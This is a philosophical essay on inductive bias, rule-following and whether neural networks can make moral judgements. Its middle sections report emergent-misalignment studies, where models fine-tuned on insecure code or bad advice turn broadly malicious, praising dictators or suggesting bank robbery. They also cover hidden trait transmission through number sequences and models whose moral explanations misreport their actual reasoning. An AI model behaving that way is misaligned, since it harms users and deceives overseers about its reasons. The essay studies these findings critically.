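Guarini trained his classifier on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Each test case could be permissible or impermissible, so there are 2²⁶⁷ (about 2.4 × 10⁸⁰) ways to label them, all compatible with a perfect score on the training cases. The 59 verdicts therefore leave the full set of permissible cases almost completely open. Yet on all 66 test cases about escaping a burden, the network gave the verdict its training was meant to produce. The probability of doing this by random guessing is about 1 in 7 × 10¹⁹.

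The training cases alone can't explain this, since they fit the other labellings equally well. The rest of the explanation is the network's inductive bias, meaning whatever leads a learner to one continuation of its examples rather than others that fit equally well. If a bias can pick out one labelling from 10⁸⁰, it might seem to make that labelling correct as well. If it did, a network could be right about cases that nobody has judged, without a moral code to make it right.

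### Why every learner needs a bias

If only three cases are open, there are eight possible labellings. A learner that predicts "permissible, permissible, impermissible" gets all three right under one labelling, two right under three, one right under another three, and none right under the last. Its average across the eight labellings is 1.5, and any other set of predictions has the same average. David Wolpert proved a general version of this in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), one of several results known as "no free lunch" theorems. With 267 open cases, every learner averages 133.5, including one that always predicts the opposite of Guarini's network.

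The theorem gives equal weight to every labelling, and nearly all labellings look like the results of coin tosses. Nobody thinks morality is like that, so a learner can do much better than chance on moral cases if its bias suits them. The theorem rules out a learner that does well on every subject by approaching each without bias.

The obvious suggestion that a good learner should prefer the simplest continuation is harder to apply than it sounds, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before some future date, say 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are green, the first new one examined after that date will be green, and if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.

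"Grue" looks more complicated because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied by adding the word "bleen", for things that are blue if somebody examines them before 2050 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise, so to them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date. Which hypothesis is simpler therefore depends on the vocabulary we start with.

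We can construct grue-like moral rules just as easily. Under one such rule, self-defence justifies a killing in each of Guarini's 59 training cases and in no other case. The rule seems absurd, but it fits the training cases perfectly, so nothing in them counts against it.

Goodman's solution was that we should rely on "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it in successful predictions. This accurately describes what people do, but it is less clear that it justifies the practice, since speakers who had always used "grue" would have just as good a record until 2050.

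### Where a network's bias comes from

Part of a network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, the way its units are connected. Guarini's classifier takes in a case phrase by phrase, so the order of the phrases can easily affect the verdict. The training procedure and the starting weights also contribute to the bias.

Imagine a network that has no hidden units and calculates its verdict as w₁ × revenge + w₂ × secrecy, where each feature is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The only training case is a killing done secretly and for revenge, with a target of −1. Any two weights that add up to −1 fit this case. Because both features are present, each correction changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights never changes. The result depends on where they started:

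| Starting weights (revenge, secrecy) | Weights after training | Output for an act of open revenge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −0.5 and −0.5 | −0.5, impermissible |
| 1.4 and 0 | 0.2 and −1.2 | +0.2, permissible |

The two networks have the same architecture and training, and both give the correct answer in the only case they were trained on. They give different answers about open revenge because of numbers that someone chose before training began.

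Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on a narrower set of examples. It starts from weights produced by earlier training on a huge amount of text, and everything the model learned in that training acts as a bias. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 until it behaved maliciously, then had it write sequences of numbers. They threw out any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 187, the section of California's penal code on murder. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it malicious. In general this worked only if both models had started from the same weights, so the effect depended on the second model's bias as well as on its training examples.

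Deep networks are also generally biased towards simple functions. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2019), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied a network with seven inputs, each either 0 or 1, two layers of 40 hidden units and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs can form 128 patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions from patterns to answers. They set the weights at random millions of times, without any training, and recorded which function the network computed each time. If all functions had been equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have appeared twice. Some functions appeared repeatedly, and these had short descriptions, such as giving the same answer to every pattern.

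*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), a follow-up with Mingard and Rees, examined how strong this preference for simplicity has to be. The number of functions that need a description of a given length roughly doubles with each extra binary digit, so the preference helps only if it is strong enough to offset that growth. It was strong enough in ordinary networks. When the researchers weakened it by using larger starting weights, networks could still fit their training data perfectly but did worse on data they had not been trained on.

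The preference for simplicity can also mislead. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues made images by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so a network could learn to sort the images by either half. It relied entirely on the digits, which are simpler. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the images, the network did no better than chance, even though the photographs were unchanged.

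Whether a preference for simplicity helps in ethics depends on what morality is like. If every moral formula has hard cases, as McDowell thinks, the simplest continuation of 59 verdicts will probably go wrong in those cases. A defender of networks can reply with Goodman's point that simplicity depends on vocabulary. A continuation that would take a person a thousand pages to write out might be simple for a large network that had already learned something close to the concept of betrayal. But the network would then be relying mostly on that concept, which it also learned from a finite number of examples.

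### Pandas and gibbons

Networks sometimes generalize from their training examples in ways that no person would. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a network a photograph of a panda, which it identified with 57.7 per cent confidence. They then changed every pixel very slightly. The photograph looked the same to a person, but the network was now 99.3 per cent confident that it showed a gibbon. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

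They explained this as the sum of many tiny effects. Suppose an image consists of 150,000 numbers, and the weights connecting them to the score for "gibbon" have an average size of 0.01. If we raise each number with a positive weight by 0.007 and lower each number with a negative weight by the same amount, the score rises by 150,000 × 0.007 × 0.01 = 10.5, which may be enough to change the answer. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

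*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Ilyas and colleagues, suggests that the network had learned real patterns rather than nonsense. The researchers made tiny changes to photographs so that a network would misclassify them, and then relabelled each one with the network's wrong answer. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and to a person nearly all the pictures seemed mislabelled. They trained a new network on these pictures alone, and it classified about 63 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, where guessing among the ten categories would have given 10 per cent. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that distinguish photographs of cats from those of dogs, although people can't see them.

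So when networks' answers in new cases differ from ours, the differences aren't random. Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that changes to an image that fool one network often fool another trained on different examples, which means that the networks generalize in similar ways that differ from ours.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

Betley and colleagues (2025) found an example closer to ethics. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by praising dictators. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues counted 20 per cent of answers as misaligned on eight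 questions they had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

The 6,000 examples fit a narrow policy of writing unsafe code when asked for code and a broad policy of harming people equally well, because they don't include any other kind of request. A bias the model already had must therefore have led it to adopt the broad policy. Which policy it adopted also depended on what the code was for. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) points out, the models didn't become malicious when they were trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

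In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. A model that had learned to give wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect appeared even when the only feedback was a score for each answer, which contains far less information than a written example. They infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents something like it. They also found a feature in the model associated with a toxic character. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better.

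Nadaf looked for such a structure before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave an open model with 14 billion parameters the same text twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. From the difference in the model's activity, Nadaf identified a few directions in its internal space, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

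This is good evidence that the bias was there first, at least in that model. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the directions matter only for its spread. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on the original code, the version for teaching led to slightly more misaligned answers than the malicious one, the opposite of what Betley and colleagues found.

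The structure probably comes from what people have written. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) traced similar features in four models to documents in a sample of a million from the web. The best matches were stories about villains and domination. A model trained on thousands of such stories has learned that characters who secretly harm people in one way usually harm them in others.

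The broad policy also seems to be easier to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues earlier found general misalignment to be a more efficient and more stable solution than the narrow kind. Zhang's team varied how fast a model learned from risky financial advice, hoping that some schedule would lead it to the narrow policy. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved much better elsewhere.

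Other researchers doubt that the effect is so robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the models misaligned, cure them and make them misaligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that scoring the same answers by a different standard can substantially change the measured rate of misalignment, and calls it an open question why narrow training has such broad effects. Zhang and colleagues also found some broad misalignment after training on the most popular answers from a chemistry forum, though less than after training on the least popular ones. Some of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than from learning to do wrong.

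Even with these doubts, emergent misalignment is in one way a very human mistake, because the models behave as if having one vice meant having others. McDowell thinks that nobody can fully have one virtue without the rest, and Churchland expected similar vices to lie close together in a trained brain. If we learned that a programmer had been secretly sabotaging his clients' work, we too would hesitate to take his medical advice, though we wouldn't start to act like him, as the model does.

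### What a network will do and what it should do

These experiments help to explain why a network continues in one way rather than another, but not what makes a continuation correct. The difference is easy to overlook because in simple cases, such as adding small numbers, a well-trained network continues correctly.

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke illustrates the difference with an invented function, "quus". If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y is their sum. Otherwise it is 5. Somebody who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus, in which case the right answer is 5. All her past sums fit both functions, just as the pupil's series up to 1000 fitted two rules.

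She might reply that she must have meant addition because she was disposed to say 125. Kripke objects that her dispositions don't cover every sum, since some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. She may also be disposed to make mistakes, such as often forgetting to carry a digit, and then the function that matches all her answers isn't addition. His main objection is that a disposition determines only what she will say, whereas what she meant by "plus" should determine what she ought to say.

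A trained network partly avoids the complaint about covering too few cases, because it gives an output for every case that anyone can encode. But the complaint about errors still applies in full. If Guarini's first network favoured Jill because of an accident in its training cases, that preference was still part of its disposition. Nothing in the weights identifies the preference for Jill as a mistake and the preference for saving lives as correct.

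Some philosophers think that dispositions can do more than Kripke allows. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, points out that a glass is brittle even though there are endlessly many ways of striking it that nobody will ever try. So a finite object can have a disposition that covers indefinitely many cases. People also have dispositions to check their answers and take some of them back. The person who forgets to carry would correct herself if she rechecked the sum, so we can say that she means the function whose answers she would stand by.

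This reply works well for a person doing arithmetic, but it is harder to apply to a network. A network changes its answers only if someone trains it again, and its new answers will be whatever the new examples favour. Further training on considerate answers will replace its malicious answers with considerate ones, while training on insecure code may do the reverse. We need to know already which answers are better to say which of these changes is a correction.

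Ruth Millikan tries to derive a standard of correctness from evolutionary history. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), she discusses the male hoverfly, which responds to a moving speck by turning in a direction that usually leads it to a female. On her account, a fly that turns the wrong way makes a mistake, even if it was always disposed to turn that way, because its ancestors reproduced by catching females. Training also selects some weights over others, so perhaps a network can make mistakes in the same sense. But the training of Guarini's classifier selected only for low error on 59 cases. Guarini also wanted it to judge well in general, but his wanting this doesn't determine which verdicts would count as judging well.

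McDowell's *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984) argues that correctness can't be built out of dispositions. If people who follow a rule are, at bottom, simply reacting as their training has disposed them to, he says, there is nothing for their reactions to be right or wrong about. For example, if we describe a traveller at a signpost only as an organism that turns left when it sees a certain shape, we can't explain why turning right would be a mistake. McDowell also rejects the view that people must always interpret a rule before they can follow it, because this leads to an endless series of interpretations. He thinks that a person who has learned the custom of using signposts just sees which way the sign points, and that we shouldn't expect to explain this in terms that leave meaning out.

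Pettit, one of the philosophers who argued that right acts must share a pattern, is more hopeful. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, he asks how creatures that had only dispositions might come to follow rules. He is interested in basic rules, which people follow without being able to define the property involved, as most of us do when we call something a game.

He begins with a pigeon that has learned to peck at triangular doors and responds to new triangles. He thinks the pigeon has beliefs about which doors are triangular, and that a simple robot that did the same would have them too. But neither can attend to triangularity itself or try to get it right. If a creature's only test for a triangle were its own inclination to peck, it could never discover a mistake, because that inclination would also determine what counted as a triangle.

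For Pettit, mistakes become possible when creatures teach and learn from one another. Suppose two of them have learned to pick out the same kind of animal and then disagree about one in the distance. If they assume they are looking for the same thing, one of them must be wrong, probably because something is interfering with its judgement, such as poor light or poor eyesight. The opinion of the majority helps them find out which one is wrong, but it is only evidence, and Pettit allows that a whole generation can be wrong. He cites a recent suggestion that people were once less sensitive to violet and missed it.

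Like Pettit's robot, Guarini's classifier responds to a pattern, possibly very reliably, but it can be wrong only because people compare its answers with something else. Pettit and McDowell disagree about whether we can explain correctness in more basic terms, but neither thinks that a disposition alone determines which answers are correct.

### Three proposals about correctness

The correct verdict can't simply be whatever the learner's inductive bias yields. That would settle every case, but only by making every learner right about every new case. The two small networks that learned about secret revenge would both be right about open revenge, although one classifies it as permissible and the other as impermissible. The image classifier that labelled an altered picture of a panda a gibbon would be right too, as would a model that had learned to write insecure code and then recommended robbing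 a bank.

A more careful version treats judgements made in good conditions as a special case. Pettit accepts that something is red if and only if it would look red to competent observers when nothing interferes with their judgement. Perhaps an act is wrong if and only if competent judges would condemn it when nothing interferes with theirs. We can identify most kinds of interference with colour judgements, such as dim light, without first deciding what is red, but in ethics we often have to decide what is wrong first. Suppose one nurse says that her colleague's affection for a patient is clouding his judgement, and he replies that it lets him notice what she has missed. They can't decide which of them is judging in good conditions without settling part of their moral disagreement.

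A possible alternative is that a verdict is correct if the community accepts it, and a network has a good inductive bias if it extends past verdicts to new cases as the community does. Developers test networks this way, and the proposal explains why calling the panda a gibbon is a mistake. It also lets trainers measure progress by holding back some of the community's verdicts and checking how many the network predicts.

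The test is only as good as the community's judgment. In the town where everyone thinks tormenting apprentices is harmless fun, a network would be correct by this test only if it agreed. The proposal also gives little guidance on cases that nobody has judged. What the community would say about such a case depends on who speaks first, how they describe it and how long people discuss it, and the community's past verdicts don't determine which of these possible discussions should count.

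McDowell's 1984 paper makes a deeper objection, aimed at Crispin Wright's reading of Wittgenstein. On that reading, the community sets the standard for whether an individual uses a word correctly, but there is no standard for the community as a whole to meet. McDowell thinks that this destroys the ordinary idea of meaning something. On the ordinary idea, people who agree on what "cruel" means commit themselves to a pattern that extends to new cases, whether or not they later recognise it. If the correct use is only whatever they go on to accept, they never made such a commitment.

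The remaining proposal is that real kinds in the world fix the correct answer, and a good bias is one that tracks them. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, and that this helps to determine what people mean. On his view, green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't, and adding, unlike quadding, is going on in the same way. Learners biased toward natural properties would then tend to be right, and their success wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion.

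This works well for a word like "water", whose samples are all H₂O. But the experiment with the relabelled cats and dogs shows that a pattern's being real isn't enough. The network found real patterns that are useful for predicting the labels on photographs, but a picture of a dog altered to have the cat pattern is still a picture of a dog. To choose between two real patterns, we have to ask which one matters for what we are doing, and the answer again depends on our own interests.

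Moral kinds may still exist. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd suggested that goodness is a cluster of things, such as friendship, freedom and cooperation, that meet important human needs and tend to support one another. People could discover more about this cluster, much as doctors do about health. A network that had learned to recognise the cluster could correct the town with the apprentices, because their suffering would count against the town's verdict whatever the town thought.

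The standard objection is Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth thought experiment. They imagine another planet whose people use the word "good" much as we do, to guide action and settle disputes, but whose use of it tracks a different natural property. For example, our use might track the best overall results, while theirs tracks respect for certain duties. If "good" named whatever property each group's usage tracks, a visitor from Earth who said it was good to break a promise for the sake of the results would not be contradicting a local who denied it. Yet it seems obvious that the two would disagree about what to do. Boyd could reply that both groups track the same cluster and one does it badly, but then he has to say which one without relying on how either group uses the word.

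On this last proposal, a network's inductive bias may be excellent evidence of which verdicts are correct, but it wouldn't make them correct, just as good eyesight lets us see what is in front of us but doesn't put it there. Bias could make verdicts correct only if correctness were whatever the bias yields, and then mistakes would be impossible.

### The same problem for people

A defender of networks can reply that people are no better off. A child learns the word "cruel" from a limited number of examples, and the theorems about learning apply to brains as much as to computers. How she applies the word to new cases depends on a nervous system she didn't design and an upbringing she didn't choose. If depending on an unchosen bias prevents a network from judging correctly, it should prevent her too.

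This reply defeats the argument that networks can't judge well simply because their examples are finite or their verdicts depend on a bias. Nobody can reasonably demand a learner without a bias, because no such learner could succeed. It would also be unfair to reject a network merely for having strange blind spots. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool several networks at once, and found that people who saw the altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second also made more mistakes.

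But the reply doesn't show that a network's bias is a good one, just as two witnesses may both rely on eyesight though one of them is colour-blind. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, make a similar point about whether mathematicians should trust a model that has always been right so far. Instead of addition, the model might have learned something like quus, which matches addition on every sum anyone has checked but differs on others. The same could in principle be true of a human mathematician. They answer that people have very similar bodies and cultures, and have long found that such departures are rare and easy to correct, whereas models were already known to go wrong in arbitrary ways.

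Some of their evidence is out of date, such as early models' trouble with multi-digit sums. Adversarial examples and emergent misalignment are better support, because those failures don't come from a lack of ability. The models learned their training examples well and then generalized in ways nobody had intended. Still, this is evidence about particular networks, and developers can change a network's inductive bias. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. How far a network could come to share the reactions that lead people to continue from examples in the same way is a separate question, and the fact that the examples are finite doesn't settle it in advance.

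### Why mathematics is different

In mathematics, people can use a powerful bias without having to trust it. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from stated definitions and axioms by fixed rules. Two lines are enough to define addition:

a + 0 = a

a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1

To calculate 68 + 57, the checker can apply the second line 57 times and the first line once, which gives 125. If a network outputs 5, the checker rejects it, regardless of how the network arrived at its answer, how often it has been right before, or whether most people would agree.

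The checker can't test whether a definition matches what people mean by "plus". If somebody entered the definition of quus instead, it would certify that 68 quus 57 is 5. Kripke's sceptic would also ask how we know we are applying the two lines correctly. But the two lines are so short, and people agree so completely about how to apply them, that in practice nobody disputes the result.

Tanswell and Berg are less impressed by proof checkers. If a model translates an ordinary proof into a language that the checker can read, the result is only as trustworthy as the translation, and the model might prove a different, easier theorem without anyone noticing. People can guard against this by reading the final statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. One of Tanswell and Berg's own examples shows how useful proof checkers can be. In 1977 Appel and Haken published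 a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They used a computer to work through nearly 1,500 cases, and critics worried about errors in the program. Georges Gonthier's *Formal Proof–The Four-Color Theorem* (2008) describes a version of the whole proof, including the computer's part, that a proof checker had verified.

Nobody has anything like this for the patient who refuses his medicine. To check a verdict about him, a program would need a definition of "permissible" that it could apply without judgement, and such a definition would be a moral code. The 267 answers in Guarini's test set can't replace that definition, because they are more verdicts of the same kind as the 59 he trained the network on.

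We can run some checks on a network's inductive bias without knowing the correct answers. If a network changes its verdict when Jack and Jill swap names, or when somebody lists the same facts in a different order, at least one of its two answers is mistaken. Tests like these can expose a bad bias even in cases that nobody has judged, but they can't confirm a good one, since a network that answered "permissible" to everything would pass them all.

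## Whether a network can share the human practices that moral judgement rests on

People seem to decide whether to trust one another's moral judgement without formal tests. A new nurse's colleagues work alongside her, hear how she explains her decisions, and gradually come to rely on her. The hospital doesn't set her 267 cases before letting her decide whether to telephone a patient's daughter. Graff thinks her colleagues can reasonably trust her without such a test because they share a form of life with her, but that it would not be reasonable to trust a neural network in the same way.

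### Graff's argument

In outline, the argument runs:

1. No code captures good moral judgement, so a machine that judged well would have to learn from examples without relying on explicit moral rules. Neural networks can do this.
2. There are indefinitely many ways to continue from any finite set of examples.
3. People who learn from the same examples mostly continue in the same way, because they share natural reactions and an upbringing.
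4. Networks share neither.
5. So a network's success on past cases gives us no good ground for trusting it on new ones.

A child must have some of the reactions in premise 3 before any teaching starts. A child who never looked where people pointed could not learn a word from somebody pointing at a dog. Upbringing adds the rest. When adults tell a child that she did wrong, they usually also compare what she did with something familiar, ask how she would feel if it happened to her, and use a certain tone of voice. Graff contrasts this with training a network, which receives a label such as "wrong", or perhaps a number for how wrong the act was.

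Graff imagines the care robot looking after a patient who must avoid gluten but sometimes forgets. The robot learns from examples to step in when he tries to buy bread. A person would understand that the point was to protect his health, but the robot may have learned only to react to things shaped like bread. If the shop starts selling gluten-free loaves, the robot will stop him from buying those too.

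Graff accepts that a network could in principle do the right thing at least as often as a good person, and concludes only that "we cannot reliably predict so in advance". He thinks we would be unwilling to let it make decisions that matter to us until we can predict this.

The step from premise 4 to the conclusion is the weakest. Two learners can behave alike for different reasons, so the lack of a shared background is a reason for doubt rather than evidence of failure. We also trust many things on statistics alone, without sharing a form of life with them. Regulators, for example, approve a vaccine if it has worked in thousands of people who resemble its future recipients. Graff himself allows that driverless cars might be worth having even if they sometimes decide wrongly, because they could prevent many deaths that human drivers would have caused. How much evidence we need seems to depend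 partly on what we would otherwise rely on.

### What the training data leave out

Graff would answer the comparison with vaccines by saying that future moral cases may not resemble the training cases. He gives two reasons to think more data would help less in ethics than it has with photographs or text.

One difficulty is that nobody can encode everything that bears on a moral decision. A photograph is a complete input for a program that classifies photographs, but a nurse deciding whether to telephone a patient's daughter may draw on what she sees and hears, and on two years of conversations with the patient. Graff regards this as a second kind of uncodifiability, which affects the training data rather than the rules.

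Societies also change quickly. A trainer can photograph objects from many angles and in many kinds of light, and be fairly confident that the photographs cover most of what a classifier will have to identify. But nobody training a network on moral cases in 1995 could have included a neighbour's drone hovering over the garden. Graff thinks people can generally tell intuitively when a new technology matters morally, although they sometimes have to correct their intuitions.

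The point about inputs works best against a network that receives one fixed description and returns a verdict, as Guarini's classifier does. A nurse on her first day doesn't know the family's history either, but we don't conclude that she lacks moral sensitivity. We expect her to notice that she needs to know more and ask. A language model can also ask questions, read the patient's notes or listen to a recording. It will still miss whatever nobody recorded or would tell it, but this limits its knowledge of the case, as it would for a morally sensitive person with the same information.

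### Filling gaps by inference

Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, doubts that a model could work out missing moral truths from the ones it has. If it could, it might not need examples of every kind of case. Queloz starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that all true things belong to a "relatively simple web of truth". If Amodei is right, a model could use the connections between truths to fill gaps in its training data and correct mistakes.

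Queloz borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a three-by-three grid contains a single x. We are told that the x isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row. From this we can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. The truths about the grid are consistent, because none contradicts another, and also coherent, because some of them support others.

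Queloz thinks we often can't rely on this in ethics. He draws on value pluralists, who hold that there are several values and that these need not fit into one system. We may know that the patient is entitled to privacy, that his illness is dangerous, and that his daughter loves him, but we can't deduce from these facts whether to telephone her. *Can Machines Act Ethically?*, in a collection edited by Ball and colleagues, ties the consistency that rationality requires to the agent's goals. But a nurse who aims to protect both her patient's privacy and his health may pursue each goal consistently and still be unable to deduce which should give way.

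If moral truths don't follow from one another, people can't deduce the missing ones either. The nurse may notice that a new case resembles an old one, but a network can also extend its verdicts by similarity. So Queloz's argument doesn't show that models will be worse than people at judging new cases, only that we shouldn't expect them to progress in ethics just because they have progressed in subjects where they can infer one truth from another.

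The loss may be greater when correcting mistakes. Queloz describes a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. Eventually the story conflicts with something the detective has firmly established, which exposes it as false. A model that had learned from the town that torments its apprentices might never encounter such a conflict. But moral beliefs are connected to some extent. The townspeople would presumably object if somebody tormented their own children, and a model could detect the similarity. How often this would happen depends on how systematic ethics is. Queloz concludes only that the less systematic it is, the more difficulty models will have. He adds that people will then have to do more of their own deliberating.

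### Learning ethics as infants learn language

Railton (2020) is more hopeful in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*. He thinks children become sensitive to what matters morally through the same general abilities they use to learn about objects, minds and language.

A comparison with language is central to Railton's case. He points out that infants hear a great deal of speech over many months, and that artificial systems have picked up much of the structure of language from exposure alone, using fairly generic methods. He uses this to challenge the view, once held by many linguists, that children hear too little speech and get too little instruction to learn a grammar without an inborn module for it. If he is right, learning ethics may not require a special module either.

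On his account, infants are always trying to predict what will happen next. Other people are the most important part of their surroundings, so they have to learn what people want and believe. By nine months they can work out a person's goal from their actions. In their second year, they try to help a stranger who is failing at a task, even when nobody encourages or rewards them. At three or four, children in a range of cultures question a rule from an adult in authority if they think it unfair or unduly harmful, so they can't just be copying adults' verdicts.

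Railton also draws on polls of students in his lectures. About 75 per cent say that it would be wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. Some psychologists explain this as an automatic recoil from killing someone with one's own hands. Railton therefore invented a case in which you would stop the trolley by beckoning to a man some distance away, who would step on to the track and die. Between 60 and 70 per cent said you shouldn't, although you would never touch him. In another case, you wave five workers off the track, and the same gesture brings a sixth man on to it. Between 70 and 90 per cent approved.

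When Railton asked the students whether they would still trust a roommate who had pushed, beckoned or waved, most said they would have less trust in one who had pushed or beckoned. They usually said that waving would make no difference. Railton suggests that the students were asking themselves what kind of person would do such a thing, and so relying on a general understanding of people. He admits that the polls are only suggestive. But if he is right, a machine that had learned enough about people might make similar judgements. He thinks it could represent what others want and give this weight in its decisions without feeling what they feel.

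This challenges Graff's appeal to shared biology. But besides predicting, the infants Railton describes are curious, and they trust and cooperate with others before they have proof that it is safe. Railton thinks a machine could start with similar dispositions, but he says he has no expertise in how to build one.

Knowing what will hurt people is also different from caring about it. Railton thinks the two are more closely linked than they seem, since psychopaths tend to have trouble controlling impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, for themselves as well as for others. He suggests that a highly intelligent system might not be able to lose its ethical sensitivity without losing some of its general intelligence. The language models that turned malicious after training on insecure code count against this, because giving harmful advice on so many subjects takes some understanding of what harms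 people.

### What a model can absorb from text

Language models strengthen one part of Railton's case. They learn to predict what people have written, and much of that writing records people's reactions. If a drunk man in a story reads his sister's diary aloud at dinner, a model can better predict what follows if it has learned that people find this outrageous, that being drunk excuses it only a little, and that a joke about it the next day may be a request for forgiveness. Cavell's list includes shared reactions of these kinds. Learning moral words also helps, if Clark is right that they pass on distinctions that earlier generations worked out.

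If this argument is sound, premise 4 is at least partly false. A language model has no human biology, but it has had something like an upbringing. Its training text includes the comparisons, the pleas to imagine how somebody else feels, and the descriptions of people's tone of voice, so this upbringing is much fuller than a list of cases labelled "right" and "wrong" could provide.

The evidence that models continue as people would is mixed. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by the MINT Lab at the Australian National University, describes a test by Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025). They gave seven models more than 10,000 disputes from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Llama 2 blamed the person asking in 79.2 per cent of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the person in 86.9 per cent. Yet the models' verdicts, taken together, came close to the human consensus.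 These are old models, and their differences may come as much from the companies' later training as from the text they learned from. But the result shows that training on a vast amount of human writing did not by itself make the models judge alike.

Text also comes from many ways of life. MINT Lab reports a comparison by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which models trained mainly on English stressed personal autonomy, while those trained on Chinese gave more weight to family and social cohesion. Children also pick up the values they grow up around, so this difference doesn't show that the models failed to learn. But these outlooks differ on questions such as whether to tell a family that a relative has refused medicine. A hospital would need to know which practices its model had absorbed and whether its patients shared them.

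### Asking a model for its reasons

Graff says that when a network goes wrong, nobody can reason with it or ask it to see things from another person's point of view. People can only retrain it, perhaps with more cases like the one it got wrong, and it can give no sign of having understood them. This is true of Guarini's classifier but no longer of networks in general. If a nurse tells a language model that her patient is lucid and that his daughter bullies him, the model can change its advice, explain why, and apply the point to the next patient she describes.

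Graff could make a better objection. He holds that we can read people's reasons and tones of voice as signs of understanding only because we share so much with them. When a colleague says "I see your point", we have long experience of how people who say this go on to behave. Training rewards a language model for replies that people find convincing, so we should expect the model to say something similar whether or not it will treat later cases differently. We should therefore discount its reply, as we discount a witness's fluent answers if we learn that a lawyer has rehearsed them with him.

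There is some evidence that models' explanations are unreliable. According to MINT Lab, Samway and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models on 640 variants of the trolley problem. The models appealed more often to duties when they reasoned before answering, and moved towards consequences when they explained an answer they had already given. If the later explanations had reported the earlier reasoning, there should have been no such shift. People also make up reasons afterwards, if Haidt is right, but for people we have evidence besides their explanations.

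Researchers have seldom tested whether the reasons a model gives for its moral verdicts are its real reasons. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Researchers asked for justifications in 33 of the papers but never investigated whether the verdicts rested on those justifications.

One way to find out is to change the case. Suppose a model advises against telephoning the daughter and gives the patient's lucidity as its reason. We can start a new conversation, describe the same patient as badly confused, and see whether the advice changes. We can also change something the model called irrelevant, such as the day of the week, and see whether the advice stays the same. If a model's reasons kept predicting its verdicts across many varied cases, they would be good evidence of sensitivity, even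 if the model lacks human biology. Graff says that a reliable system must do the right thing in situations it might have faced as well as in those it did face, and varying the case is a way to test this. Some doubt would remain about cases unlike any tested.

Models also differ from people in how they retain corrections. A colleague who accepts a criticism will usually remember it days later. A user's correction doesn't change a language model's weights, so it affects other conversations only if somebody stores it or uses it in further training. Further training can have unintended effects, as the experiments with insecure code showed. So Graff is right that there is less reason to expect lasting improvement from correcting a model than from correcting a person, but he is wrong that the model can't respond to the correction at all.

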